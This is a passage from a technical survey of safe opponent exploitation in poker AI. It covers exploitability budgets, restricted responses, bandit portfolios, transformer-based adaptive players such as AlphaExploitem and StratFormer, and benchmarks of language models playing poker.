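Here ε* is the lowest exploitability that can be reached by changing play only within the subgames, and Δ measures how far the blueprint's values are from those of the strategy that reaches it. The term τ is the largest relative difference between the model's probability for a hand and its equilibrium probability. If the model makes one hand twice as likely as in equilibrium and changes the others less, τ is 1. In that case, the added risk is at most 5Δ when α is 0.2, compared with 2Δ when α is 0, and for this τ there is no guarantee once α reaches 1/3. The guarantee is therefore weakest against opponents whose choice of hands differs most from equilibrium, who may also be the most profitable to exploit.

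Both methods assume that the opponent will play well for the rest of the hand. They exploit what earlier mistakes reveal about the opponent's cards, but they don't exploit future mistakes.

*SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods in Leduc hold'em, starting from a strategy computed with CFR. Against weak opponents, SES gained 0.056 and OX-Search 0.059 over the starting strategy, while restricted Nash responses gained 0.041. Against the opponent that hurt each method most, SES did 0.035 worse than the starting strategy and OX-Search 0.030 worse. OX-Search's exploitability was 0.041, compared with 0.016 for the starting strategy. An exact adaptation-safe search from that strategy would have kept this at or below 0.016, so the theoretical guarantee did not hold for this implementation.

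### Checking a counter-strategy before playing it

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, published in July 2026, avoids relying on the way a strategy was built. Its program computes a counter-strategy, measures that strategy's exploitability and plays it only if the result is within a budget. The method, called confidence-scheduled restricted responses, has four steps:

1. **Test for deviations.** The program groups similar information sets in Leduc hold'em into 12 pools, according to the betting round, the strength of the opponent's hand and whether the opponent faces a raise. When the opponent's card stays hidden, it divides the observation among the cards they could hold. It then calculates a confidence interval for the frequency of each action in each pool, 30 in all. The intervals allow for repeated checking, so the chance of any false alarm during the match is at most 5 per cent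 under the study's statistical assumptions. The program flags an action only if the whole interval is more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency.
2. **Build a cautious model.** For each flagged action, the program takes the end of the interval nearest to equilibrium. If the equilibrium frequency of raising is 20 per cent and the interval runs from 45 to 75 per cent, the model adds 25 points to the equilibrium probability of raising at each information set in the pool. Pools without a flag stay at equilibrium.
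3. **Solve at several levels of p.** The program computes restricted responses with CFR+, using values of p from 0 to 0.9. It does this at six points in an 800-hand match, and can raise p by at most two levels each time.
4. **Check the result.** For each candidate, the program works through the whole game tree to find the opponent's best response. If the candidate's exploitability is above the budget, the program discards it and keeps or lowers the current level of p.

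If v is the game value and B is the exploitability of the strategy in use, the player's expected result on the next hand is at least v − B, even if the opponent knows the strategy. This bound doesn't depend on the opponent model, so an error in the model can reduce profits but can't push the expected result below v − B. The bound needs adjusting only for any error in the calculated value of v.

The study tested 24 opponents in Leduc hold'em. Half made one or two obvious blunders, such as folding the best possible hand. The other half, labelled "diffuse", deviated slightly from equilibrium at every decision. The budget was 0.15 chips a hand. The table shows average gains over the game value in the last fifth of each 800-hand match.

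| Method | Gain (chips a hand) | Opponents exploited | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response with perfect knowledge | 1.169 | 24 | 6.11 |
| Simple mixture | 0.227 | 13 | 2.04 |
| Confidence-scheduled response | 0.209 | 13 | 0.150 |
| Restricted response, p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 | 0.143 |
| All-or-nothing rule | 0.034 | 11 | Not calculated |

Under the all-or-nothing rule, the player follows the equilibrium strategy until the opponent appears to have a weakness, then tries a counter-strategy on a tenth of hands. The player switches to a full best response only when the winnings confirm the weakness. Against three opponents, the trials never gave a clear result and lost money.

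The simple mixture played a best response to the same cautious model half the time and the equilibrium otherwise. It won slightly more than the scheduled method but was almost 14 times as exploitable. A best response can be extreme even when the model is close to equilibrium, as in the nodelocking example, where a three-point difference in calling was enough to justify betting every jack.

The fixed restricted response did nearly as well as the scheduled one and stayed within the budget, so much of the benefit came from the restricted response itself. But nothing forced the fixed response to stay within the budget, and in a smaller comparison, fixing p at 0.7 produced an exploitability of 0.248. With a budget of 0.30 instead, the scheduled method won about as much as the response with p fixed at 0.7 and was about as exploitable.

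### Decoys and the price of evidence

An opponent can deliberately show a weakness, wait for the program to adapt and then exploit the adapted strategy. Ge and colleagues call this the "being taught and exploited" problem. The July 2026 study tested it with a decoy opponent that played badly until the program began to exploit its mistakes, then switched to a best response. The program lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand with a budget and 1.25 without one. Without the budget, it lost more than 3 chips on some hands.

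A second adaptive opponent played a best response to the program's current strategy on every hand. It won 1.79 chips a hand from the version without a budget, but its expected profit from the version with a budget never rose above 0.063. These two opponents, and a third that played the equilibrium for 400 hands before deviating, never exceeded the limit in 12,000 hands.

The budget limits losses from a mistaken model, but it doesn't help the program find weaknesses. To tell a frequency of 28 per cent from an equilibrium frequency of 10 per cent, the program needs around 1,000 observations in that pool, and 800 hands provide only 40 to 155. In a separate test with longer matches, the program exploited one of the 12 diffuse opponents after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. However, it lost about 0.002 chips a hand over the whole match to each of two of those seven.

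The program can also miss large mistakes if they are rare. In a version of Leduc with five card ranks, three opponents blundered with a pair when facing a bet. A best response would have won at least 1.30 chips a hand from each, but the program won nothing extra in 800 hands because it saw too few of those situations to confirm the mistake. In liar's dice, where both players reveal their dice at the end of every game, it gained 0.181 a game, compared with 0.031 for the all-or-nothing rule.

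The budget can also limit profits after the program has enough evidence. In a 5,000-hand match against one opponent who called too often, the all-or-nothing rule eventually switched to a full best response and gained 0.65 chips a hand, while the budgeted program gained 0.20.

### A budget for the whole session

SafeAdapt-Poker (Hu and colleagues, October 2026) limits how much a program may change its strategy over a session. The program starts with a fixed CFR strategy, called the anchor. A neural network uses the public history of the match to generate possible changes, and the program evaluates different mixtures of these changes and the anchor.

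Each change uses up part of the budget. The cost of playing π instead of the anchor π₀ at a decision is at least the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

If the anchor strategy bets and checks equally often, betting 60 per cent of the time gives a divergence of about 0.02, or half of a session limit of 0.04. The program can't add an action that the anchor never uses, because the divergence would be infinite. Once it reaches the limit, it plays the anchor strategy for the rest of the session.

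Before each decision, the program estimates the risk that a change will lose more than a set amount if the program then returns to the anchor. It also estimates how much future profit it would give up by spending the budget now. To train the second estimate, Hu and colleagues simulated pairs of sessions with the same cards and opponent but different remaining budgets. They then tested the program in sessions with many small opportunities early and fewer, larger ones later. The program still had enough budget for 78 per cent of the large opportunities, compared with 63 per cent for a version that ignored future profit.

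The program detects a change of style by comparing the opponent's recent actions with their longer history. If the difference is too large, it returns to the anchor and collects new evidence, but doesn't recover the budget it has used.

In Leduc hold'em, SafeAdapt-Poker gained 0.072 over the anchor against weak opponents and did 0.013 worse than the anchor against its most difficult opponent. Both figures were better than those for SES and OX-Search. An unrestricted best response to the opponent model gained 0.110 but did 0.185 worse in the most difficult case. Varying the budget produced a similar trade-off:

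| Session budget | Gain against weak opponents | Change against most difficult opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Very small | 0.026 | −0.005 |
| Small | 0.044 | −0.008 |
| Medium | 0.063 | −0.012 |
| Large | 0.075 | −0.020 |
| Unlimited | 0.104 | −0.092 |

Removing the limit increased the gain by more than a third, but made the loss almost five times as large.

Hu and colleagues also tested four kinds of change in the opponent: from cautious to loose play, from aggressive to passive play, a gradual drift, and a decoy followed by a switch. They counted how many hands each program needed to get consistently ahead of the anchor again. In the decoy test, SafeAdapt-Poker needed 12 hands, OX-Search 23, and a program that only counted actions 42. Without its change detector, SafeAdapt-Poker averaged 25 hands in the main test instead of 9.

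The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. If a session's result always lies between −U and U, a budget of B limits the difference between the program's expected result and the anchor's to $U\sqrt{2B}$. A player can win or lose up to 13 chips on a hand of Leduc, so a budget of 0.04 allows an average difference of 13 × √0.08 ≈ 3.7 chips a hand. By comparison, a player who folded to every bet could never lose more than the one-chip ante. The experiments therefore show small losses only against the opponents that Hu and colleagues tested, and the proof does not rule out much larger losses against others.

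They also tested versions of the program on complete practice sessions and rejected any whose estimated losses were too high after allowing for sampling error. This gives some statistical assurance, but only for opponents like those in the practice sessions.

### Which guarantees need an exact calculation

These methods all call themselves safe, but they limit different things.

| Method | What it limits | Measured against | Exact calculation |
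|---|---|---|---|
| Gift accounting | Expected loss over the match | Game value | Whole game, after every hand |
| Gift accounting without an exact equilibrium | Expected loss over the match | Starting strategy's worst case | Whole game, after every hand |
| OX-Search | Exploitability of the new strategy | Blueprint's exploitability | Remainder of the current hand |
| Confidence-scheduled response | Expected loss on each hand | Game value | Whole game, for every candidate |
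| SafeAdapt-Poker | Total change in strategy | Anchor | None for the KL limit |

Over 1,000 hands of Leduc, gift accounting allows no expected loss below the game value, while a budget of 0.15 chips a hand allows an expected loss of up to 150 chips below it. In return, the budgeted program doesn't have to wait for a gift before exploiting a player who folds too many queens. These limits apply only to expected losses, so bad luck with the cards can still make the actual loss larger.

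A guarantee can also be probabilistic. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* describes a method that keeps a set of possible opponent strategies, which contains the true one with high probability. The player's expected payoff is then above the game value with high probability, but the guarantee can fail if the set excludes the true strategy.

Most of this work covers two-player zero-sum games. Jeary and Turrini suggest extending their version to more players, because any fixed strategy has a worst-case result even in games without a single value. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) proposes a generalised restricted response for games with more players, in which each opponent follows a model with some probability and otherwise plays a best response.

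The strongest guarantees are practical only in small games. In Leduc, the July 2026 program needed about seven seconds to compute a candidate and three milliseconds to check it. In limit hold'em, an exact check would take months of processor time. No-limit hold'em is far larger, and local best response, the usual substitute for an exact check there, can't prove that a strategy is within a loss budget.

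## Players prepared in advance for many kinds of opponent

A program can avoid slow calculations during a match by computing several counter-strategies beforehand and learning only which one to use. It can also use a neural network trained against many opponents in advance, so that the network can adjust to a new one without further training.

### Implicit modelling

Bard, Johanson and colleagues (2013), in *Online Implicit Agent Modelling*, took the first approach. Their implicit model estimates how much each prepared strategy would win from this opponent, rather than the opponent's action probabilities. With four strategies, the model is four numbers, however large the game is.

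Bard and colleagues built a player for heads-up limit hold'em from the records of 13 programs in the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The records covered at least 8.4 million hands for each program, with all cards visible. For each program, they used CFR to compute a data biased response, which relies on the records only where there are enough of them. They tuned the responses so that a best responder in the same abstraction could win only about 100 millibets a hand from each. Each computation also produced a strategy for the simulated opponent, which they used to mimic the original program.

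The researchers also made a portfolio of only four responses, because a large one takes longer to learn about. They started with an empty portfolio and repeatedly added the response that most increased total winnings against the mimics, assuming that the player always picked the best available response to each. Later additions help less and less, and in problems with this property the greedy method always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible total.

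During a match, the player uses a version of Exp4, a bandit algorithm. If $\hat U_k$ is the estimated total that strategy k would have won so far, its weight is proportional to

$$e^{\eta \hat U_k},$$

where η controls how quickly the weights change. Each strategy keeps a weight of at least 2 per cent, and the player uses the weighted mixture. The original Exp4 guarantees low regret even against an adversary, but only compared with the strategies in the portfolio. The player may miss a much better response that nobody prepared.

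Mixing the strategies doesn't add risk, because an opponent can win no more from a mixture than the weighted average of what best responses could win from its parts. The player's exploitability in the abstraction therefore stays at about 100 millibets a hand, whatever the weights are.

### Learning about several strategies from one hand

The program can use a hand played with the mixture to update its estimate for every strategy in the mixture. For each strategy, it multiplies the hand's result by the probability that the strategy would have made the player's choices, then divides by the probability that the mixture would have made them.

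Suppose a portfolio for the first player in Kuhn poker has two equally weighted strategies, A and B. Both check every queen. If the opponent then bets, A calls two thirds of the time and B always folds, so the mixture calls a third of the time. The table shows the estimates when the opponent is bluffing with a jack.

| Player's action | Probability | Result | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
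| Call | 1/3 | 2 | 2 × (2/3)/(1/3) = 4 | 0 |
| Fold | 2/3 | −1 | −1 × (1/3)/(2/3) = −0.5 | −1 × 1/(2/3) = −1.5 |
| Average | | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The averages are what each strategy would earn in this situation. The method fails if a strategy would sometimes take an action that the mixture never takes. The minimum weights prevent this failure. A bandit algorithm that plays one strategy at a time, such as UCB, can't safely use the method because its current strategy may never take some actions that the others would.

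Bard and colleagues reduced the effect of luck in two further ways. Wherever the player could have folded, the program can calculate exactly how much the player would have lost by folding. Because the opponent can't see the player's cards, the program can also estimate what each strategy would have earned with other cards against the same actions. The second method is slightly biased if the opponent's cards stay hidden, because changing the player's cards changes which cards the opponent could hold.

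The table below shows average winnings, in millibets per hand, over matches of 3,000 hands. The four mimics imitate the programs that the small portfolio's responses targeted.

| Player | Against the four mimics | Against all 13 mimics |
|---|---|---|
| Near-equilibrium strategy | 369 | 174 |
| Best single response in the small portfolio | 606 | – |
| One response to the four programs' combined records | 683 | 275 |
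| Portfolio with UCB | 680 | 275 |
| Full portfolio with Exp4 | 660 | 290 |
| Small portfolio with Exp4 | 733 | 293 |

Most of the improvement over equilibrium came from preparation. A single fixed response to the combined records achieved about 85 per cent of the small portfolio's gain in both tests, and adapting during the match added the rest. The mimics came from the same records as the responses, so these tests favoured the prepared players.

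### Total winnings and elimination

A harder test used programs from the 2011 competition, for which the portfolio had no tailored responses. The competition ranked programs in two ways. One ranking used average winnings against all other entrants. The other repeatedly removed the program with the lowest winnings and recalculated the results among the rest, until one was left.

The two rankings can have different winners. Suppose an exploiting program wins 700 millibets a hand from a weak program, while an equilibrium program wins 300 from the weak program and 20 from the exploiting program. The exploiting program averages (700 − 20)/2 = 340 and the equilibrium program averages (300 + 20)/2 = 160. But once the weak program is eliminated, the equilibrium program wins because it beats the exploiting program by 20 millibets a hand.

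Bard and colleagues replaced their university's 2011 entry, Hyperborean, with the small portfolio and recalculated the ranking by total winnings. Hyperborean had come third with 224 ± 6 millibets a hand. The small portfolio came first with 317 ± 5, ahead of the original winner, Calamari, with 277 ± 4. The full portfolio also came first, but its lead over Calamari was within the margin of error.

The portfolio's 93-millibet improvement came from winning more from weak programs, without doing measurably better against strong ones. The eight programs that lost money overall lost a combined 104 millibets more than they had with Hyperborean in the field, and the weakest, TellBot, accounted for 45 of this. The nine stronger programs did about 12 better in total, a difference small enough to be luck. Bard and colleagues tested only the ranking by total winnings. Ranking by elimination would have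 removed the weak programs first, which would have taken away most of the portfolio's advantage.

The competition ended in 2018. According to *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, its strict limits on computing no longer suited programs that search during play.

### AlphaExploitem

Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a network to adapt by giving it a record of earlier hands. They started from AlphaHoldem, a poker program trained by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they earned more than expected. AlphaHoldem processes the cards and the current hand's betting separately, then combines them to choose an action.

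AlphaExploitem adds a third input containing every action and revealed card from earlier hands against the same opponent. One transformer, a type of network that learns which parts of a sequence matter, summarises each earlier hand. A second transformer combines these summaries into a description of the match so far. The network's parameters stay fixed during a match, so it adapts only through this description.

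During training, it played 100-hand sessions against three groups of opponents:

- a league of its strongest past versions;
- hand-written players with obvious flaws, seven in Kuhn poker and eight in Leduc hold'em;
- a wider selection of its own past versions, which might have less obvious flaws.

Murgoci and colleagues then tested it against the same flawed players and against others it had not faced before. The new players were variations on similar styles, such as a "maniac" that raised 75 per cent of the time instead of 95. The table shows average winnings in big blinds a hand. The last column gives the average of the best-response values they calculated for each opponent.

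| Game and opponents | Equilibrium | AlphaExploitem without history | AlphaExploitem with history | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, familiar | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, unfamiliar | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Leduc, familiar | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, unfamiliar | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |

Hiding earlier hands from the same trained network cut its winnings by at least half, which is good evidence that it used them to adapt. In Leduc poker, it won slightly more from unfamiliar opponents than from familiar ones, but only because the unfamiliar ones were easier to exploit. It won about 72 per cent of the best-response value against familiar opponents and 60 per cent against unfamiliar ones. In Kuhn poker, the share fell from 94 per cent against familiar opponents to 49 per cent against unfamiliar ones.

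AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even against an equilibrium strategy in Leduc. Murgoci and colleagues take this as evidence of robust play, but they did not measure AlphaExploitem's worst-case exploitability. A player can break even against an equilibrium strategy and still be highly exploitable. For example, a player who always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors breaks even on average against the equilibrium strategy but loses every round to an opponent who always chooses paper.

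### StratFormer

Caen and colleagues' StratFormer, also a transformer, learns from calculated answers instead of rewards. At each decision by either player, it receives the visible cards, the pot size and the opponent's fold, call and raise rates in five types of situation. It outputs its own action probabilities and a prediction of the opponent's next action.

Caen and colleagues first trained it to imitate a CFR equilibrium, reaching 96 per cent agreement. They then trained it in two phases against 50 opponents, all made by distorting that equilibrium. In the first phase, the program played mostly the equilibrium strategy while the network learned to predict its opponents. In the second, the network learned from a mixture of equilibrium actions and best responses to each training opponent. For an opponent with exploitability ε, in big blinds a hand, the weight on the equilibrium actions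 was

$$\lambda(\varepsilon) = 0.35\,\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{\varepsilon}{0.40}\right).$$

An opponent with an exploitability of 0.20 therefore had a weight of 0.175. Above 0.40, the network learned only from best responses.

This schedule depends on the opponent's exploitability, not the network's. It trains the network to play cautiously against opponents with few weaknesses, but doesn't limit how much StratFormer can lose if it misjudges an opponent or the opponent changes strategy. Caen and colleagues did not report StratFormer's own exploitability.

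The 12 test opponents were new, but were created by distorting the equilibrium strategy in the same way as before. StratFormer won an average of 0.106 big blinds a hand more than the equilibrium strategy, about 23 per cent of what best responses could have gained. One extreme maniac accounted for almost two thirds of the total gain, and without that opponent the average was 0.041. StratFormer did worse than equilibrium against four of the twelve, including a loss of 0.171 against a player who called slightly too often. Caen and colleagues suggest that it bluffed too much against this player, who rarely folded.

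StratFormer did 0.050 worse against the equilibrium than an equilibrium player would have done. A version trained from the start on best responses alone did 0.101 worse and gained about the same on average against weak opponents. That version had a shorter test, so the comparison is rough.

### Opponents outside the training population

The reinforcement-learning objective for a network with parameters θ is to maximise its average reward over a population D of opponents:

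$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{o\sim D}\big[u(\pi_\theta,o)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the network's strategy, including its use of earlier hands, and u is its average payoff against opponent o. StratFormer's training also averages over a population, but measures how closely the network matches the calculated answers. In CFR self-play, by contrast, the opponent's regrets change whenever the learner's strategy can be exploited, so the opponent learns to exploit it.

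Training a network without memory to maximise its average reward produces a best response to the population as a whole. Suppose some second players in Kuhn poker fold every queen to a bet, while the rest call with every queen. Betting every jack is better on average than checking if more than two thirds of the population are folders, although it loses heavily to the callers. A network with memory can start by betting jacks and stop if it is called too often. An ideal network would play a Bayesian best response, with the training population as its prior.

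Training does not teach even an ideal network to handle behaviour that its training opponents never show. If none of them bluffs with a jack, the network will fold every queen to a bet, as CFR learned to do against the fixed player who never bluffed.

AlphaExploitem's league makes such gaps less likely because its past versions can find new tactics during training. Its results against unfamiliar players also show that a network can generalise to some extent. But neither study tested an opponent designed to exploit the finished network. The portfolio is better protected against such an opponent because each of its strategies has limited exploitability, which restricts losses even to an opponent unlike any in the 2010 records. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* goes further by measuring each strategy's exploitability in the full game before using it. Given an exact model of an opponent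 who called much too often, its restricted response gained 46 per cent as much as the best response and was only 6 per cent as exploitable.

### Language models at poker

Large language models have learned about poker from text, including strategy books and discussions of solver output. Several studies in 2026 measured how well they play. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* had each model play 5,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em against its near-equilibrium program, using AIVAT to reduce the effect of luck. The best model, GPT-5.3, lost 160 ± 30 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. GPT-4 lost 1,362 mbb per hand, about twice as much as a player who always folded would lose.

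In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) tested newer models against the same program for at least 5,000 hands each. They also wrote a system that classified the situation, supplied relevant expert advice and narrowed the choice to a few reasonable actions. The table shows results in mbb, with standard errors.

| Player | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
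| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 |
| Expert rules without a language model | – | −132 ± 19 |

GPT-5.5 and the expert rules did equally well separately, and combining them did better than either. With the system, all three models lost less than Slumbot, which lost 194 ± 41 mbb to the same program in an earlier match.

In both studies, the models had no record of earlier hands, so they could not adapt to their opponent between hands. Their opponent didn't adapt either, so it could not exploit predictable play. For example, GPT-5.3 re-raised only its very best starting hands, and an observant opponent could have responded by folding. A small loss in these matches therefore doesn't mean that a model is hard to exploit.

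In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the chance to adapt to one another. Each model played about 180,000 hands and, within each 100-hand episode, could see all the earlier hands, including folded cards. The models were told to play an equilibrium strategy by default and deviate to exploit the opponent. GPT-5.2 won the most, at 466 mbb, and beat all nine opponents. Grok 4 beat only three opponents but came third in total winnings. Exploiting programs can likewise rank highly by total winnings in the computer poker competition. But Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues did not compare play with and without the history, so the results don't show how much any model adapted. They also included no equilibrium program.

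Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, made that comparison in six types of task, including poker against scripted opponents with hidden weaknesses. They measured learning as the difference between a system's results with and without its earlier experience. The best system, which gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 its full history, achieved 25 per cent of the possible improvement across the six types. Systems with specialised memory tools generally did worse than those that simply kept the history.

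Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, tested whether three small language models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, adapted to their opponents. The models played five games, including Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, against a CFR+ equilibrium and three other opponents. When given a summary of earlier hands, with or without a transcript, the models often became less likely to repeat the same action regardless of the situation. But there was no clear evidence that they got closer to a best response as a match went on. The study also did not control for the possibility that longer prompts alone changed how the models played.
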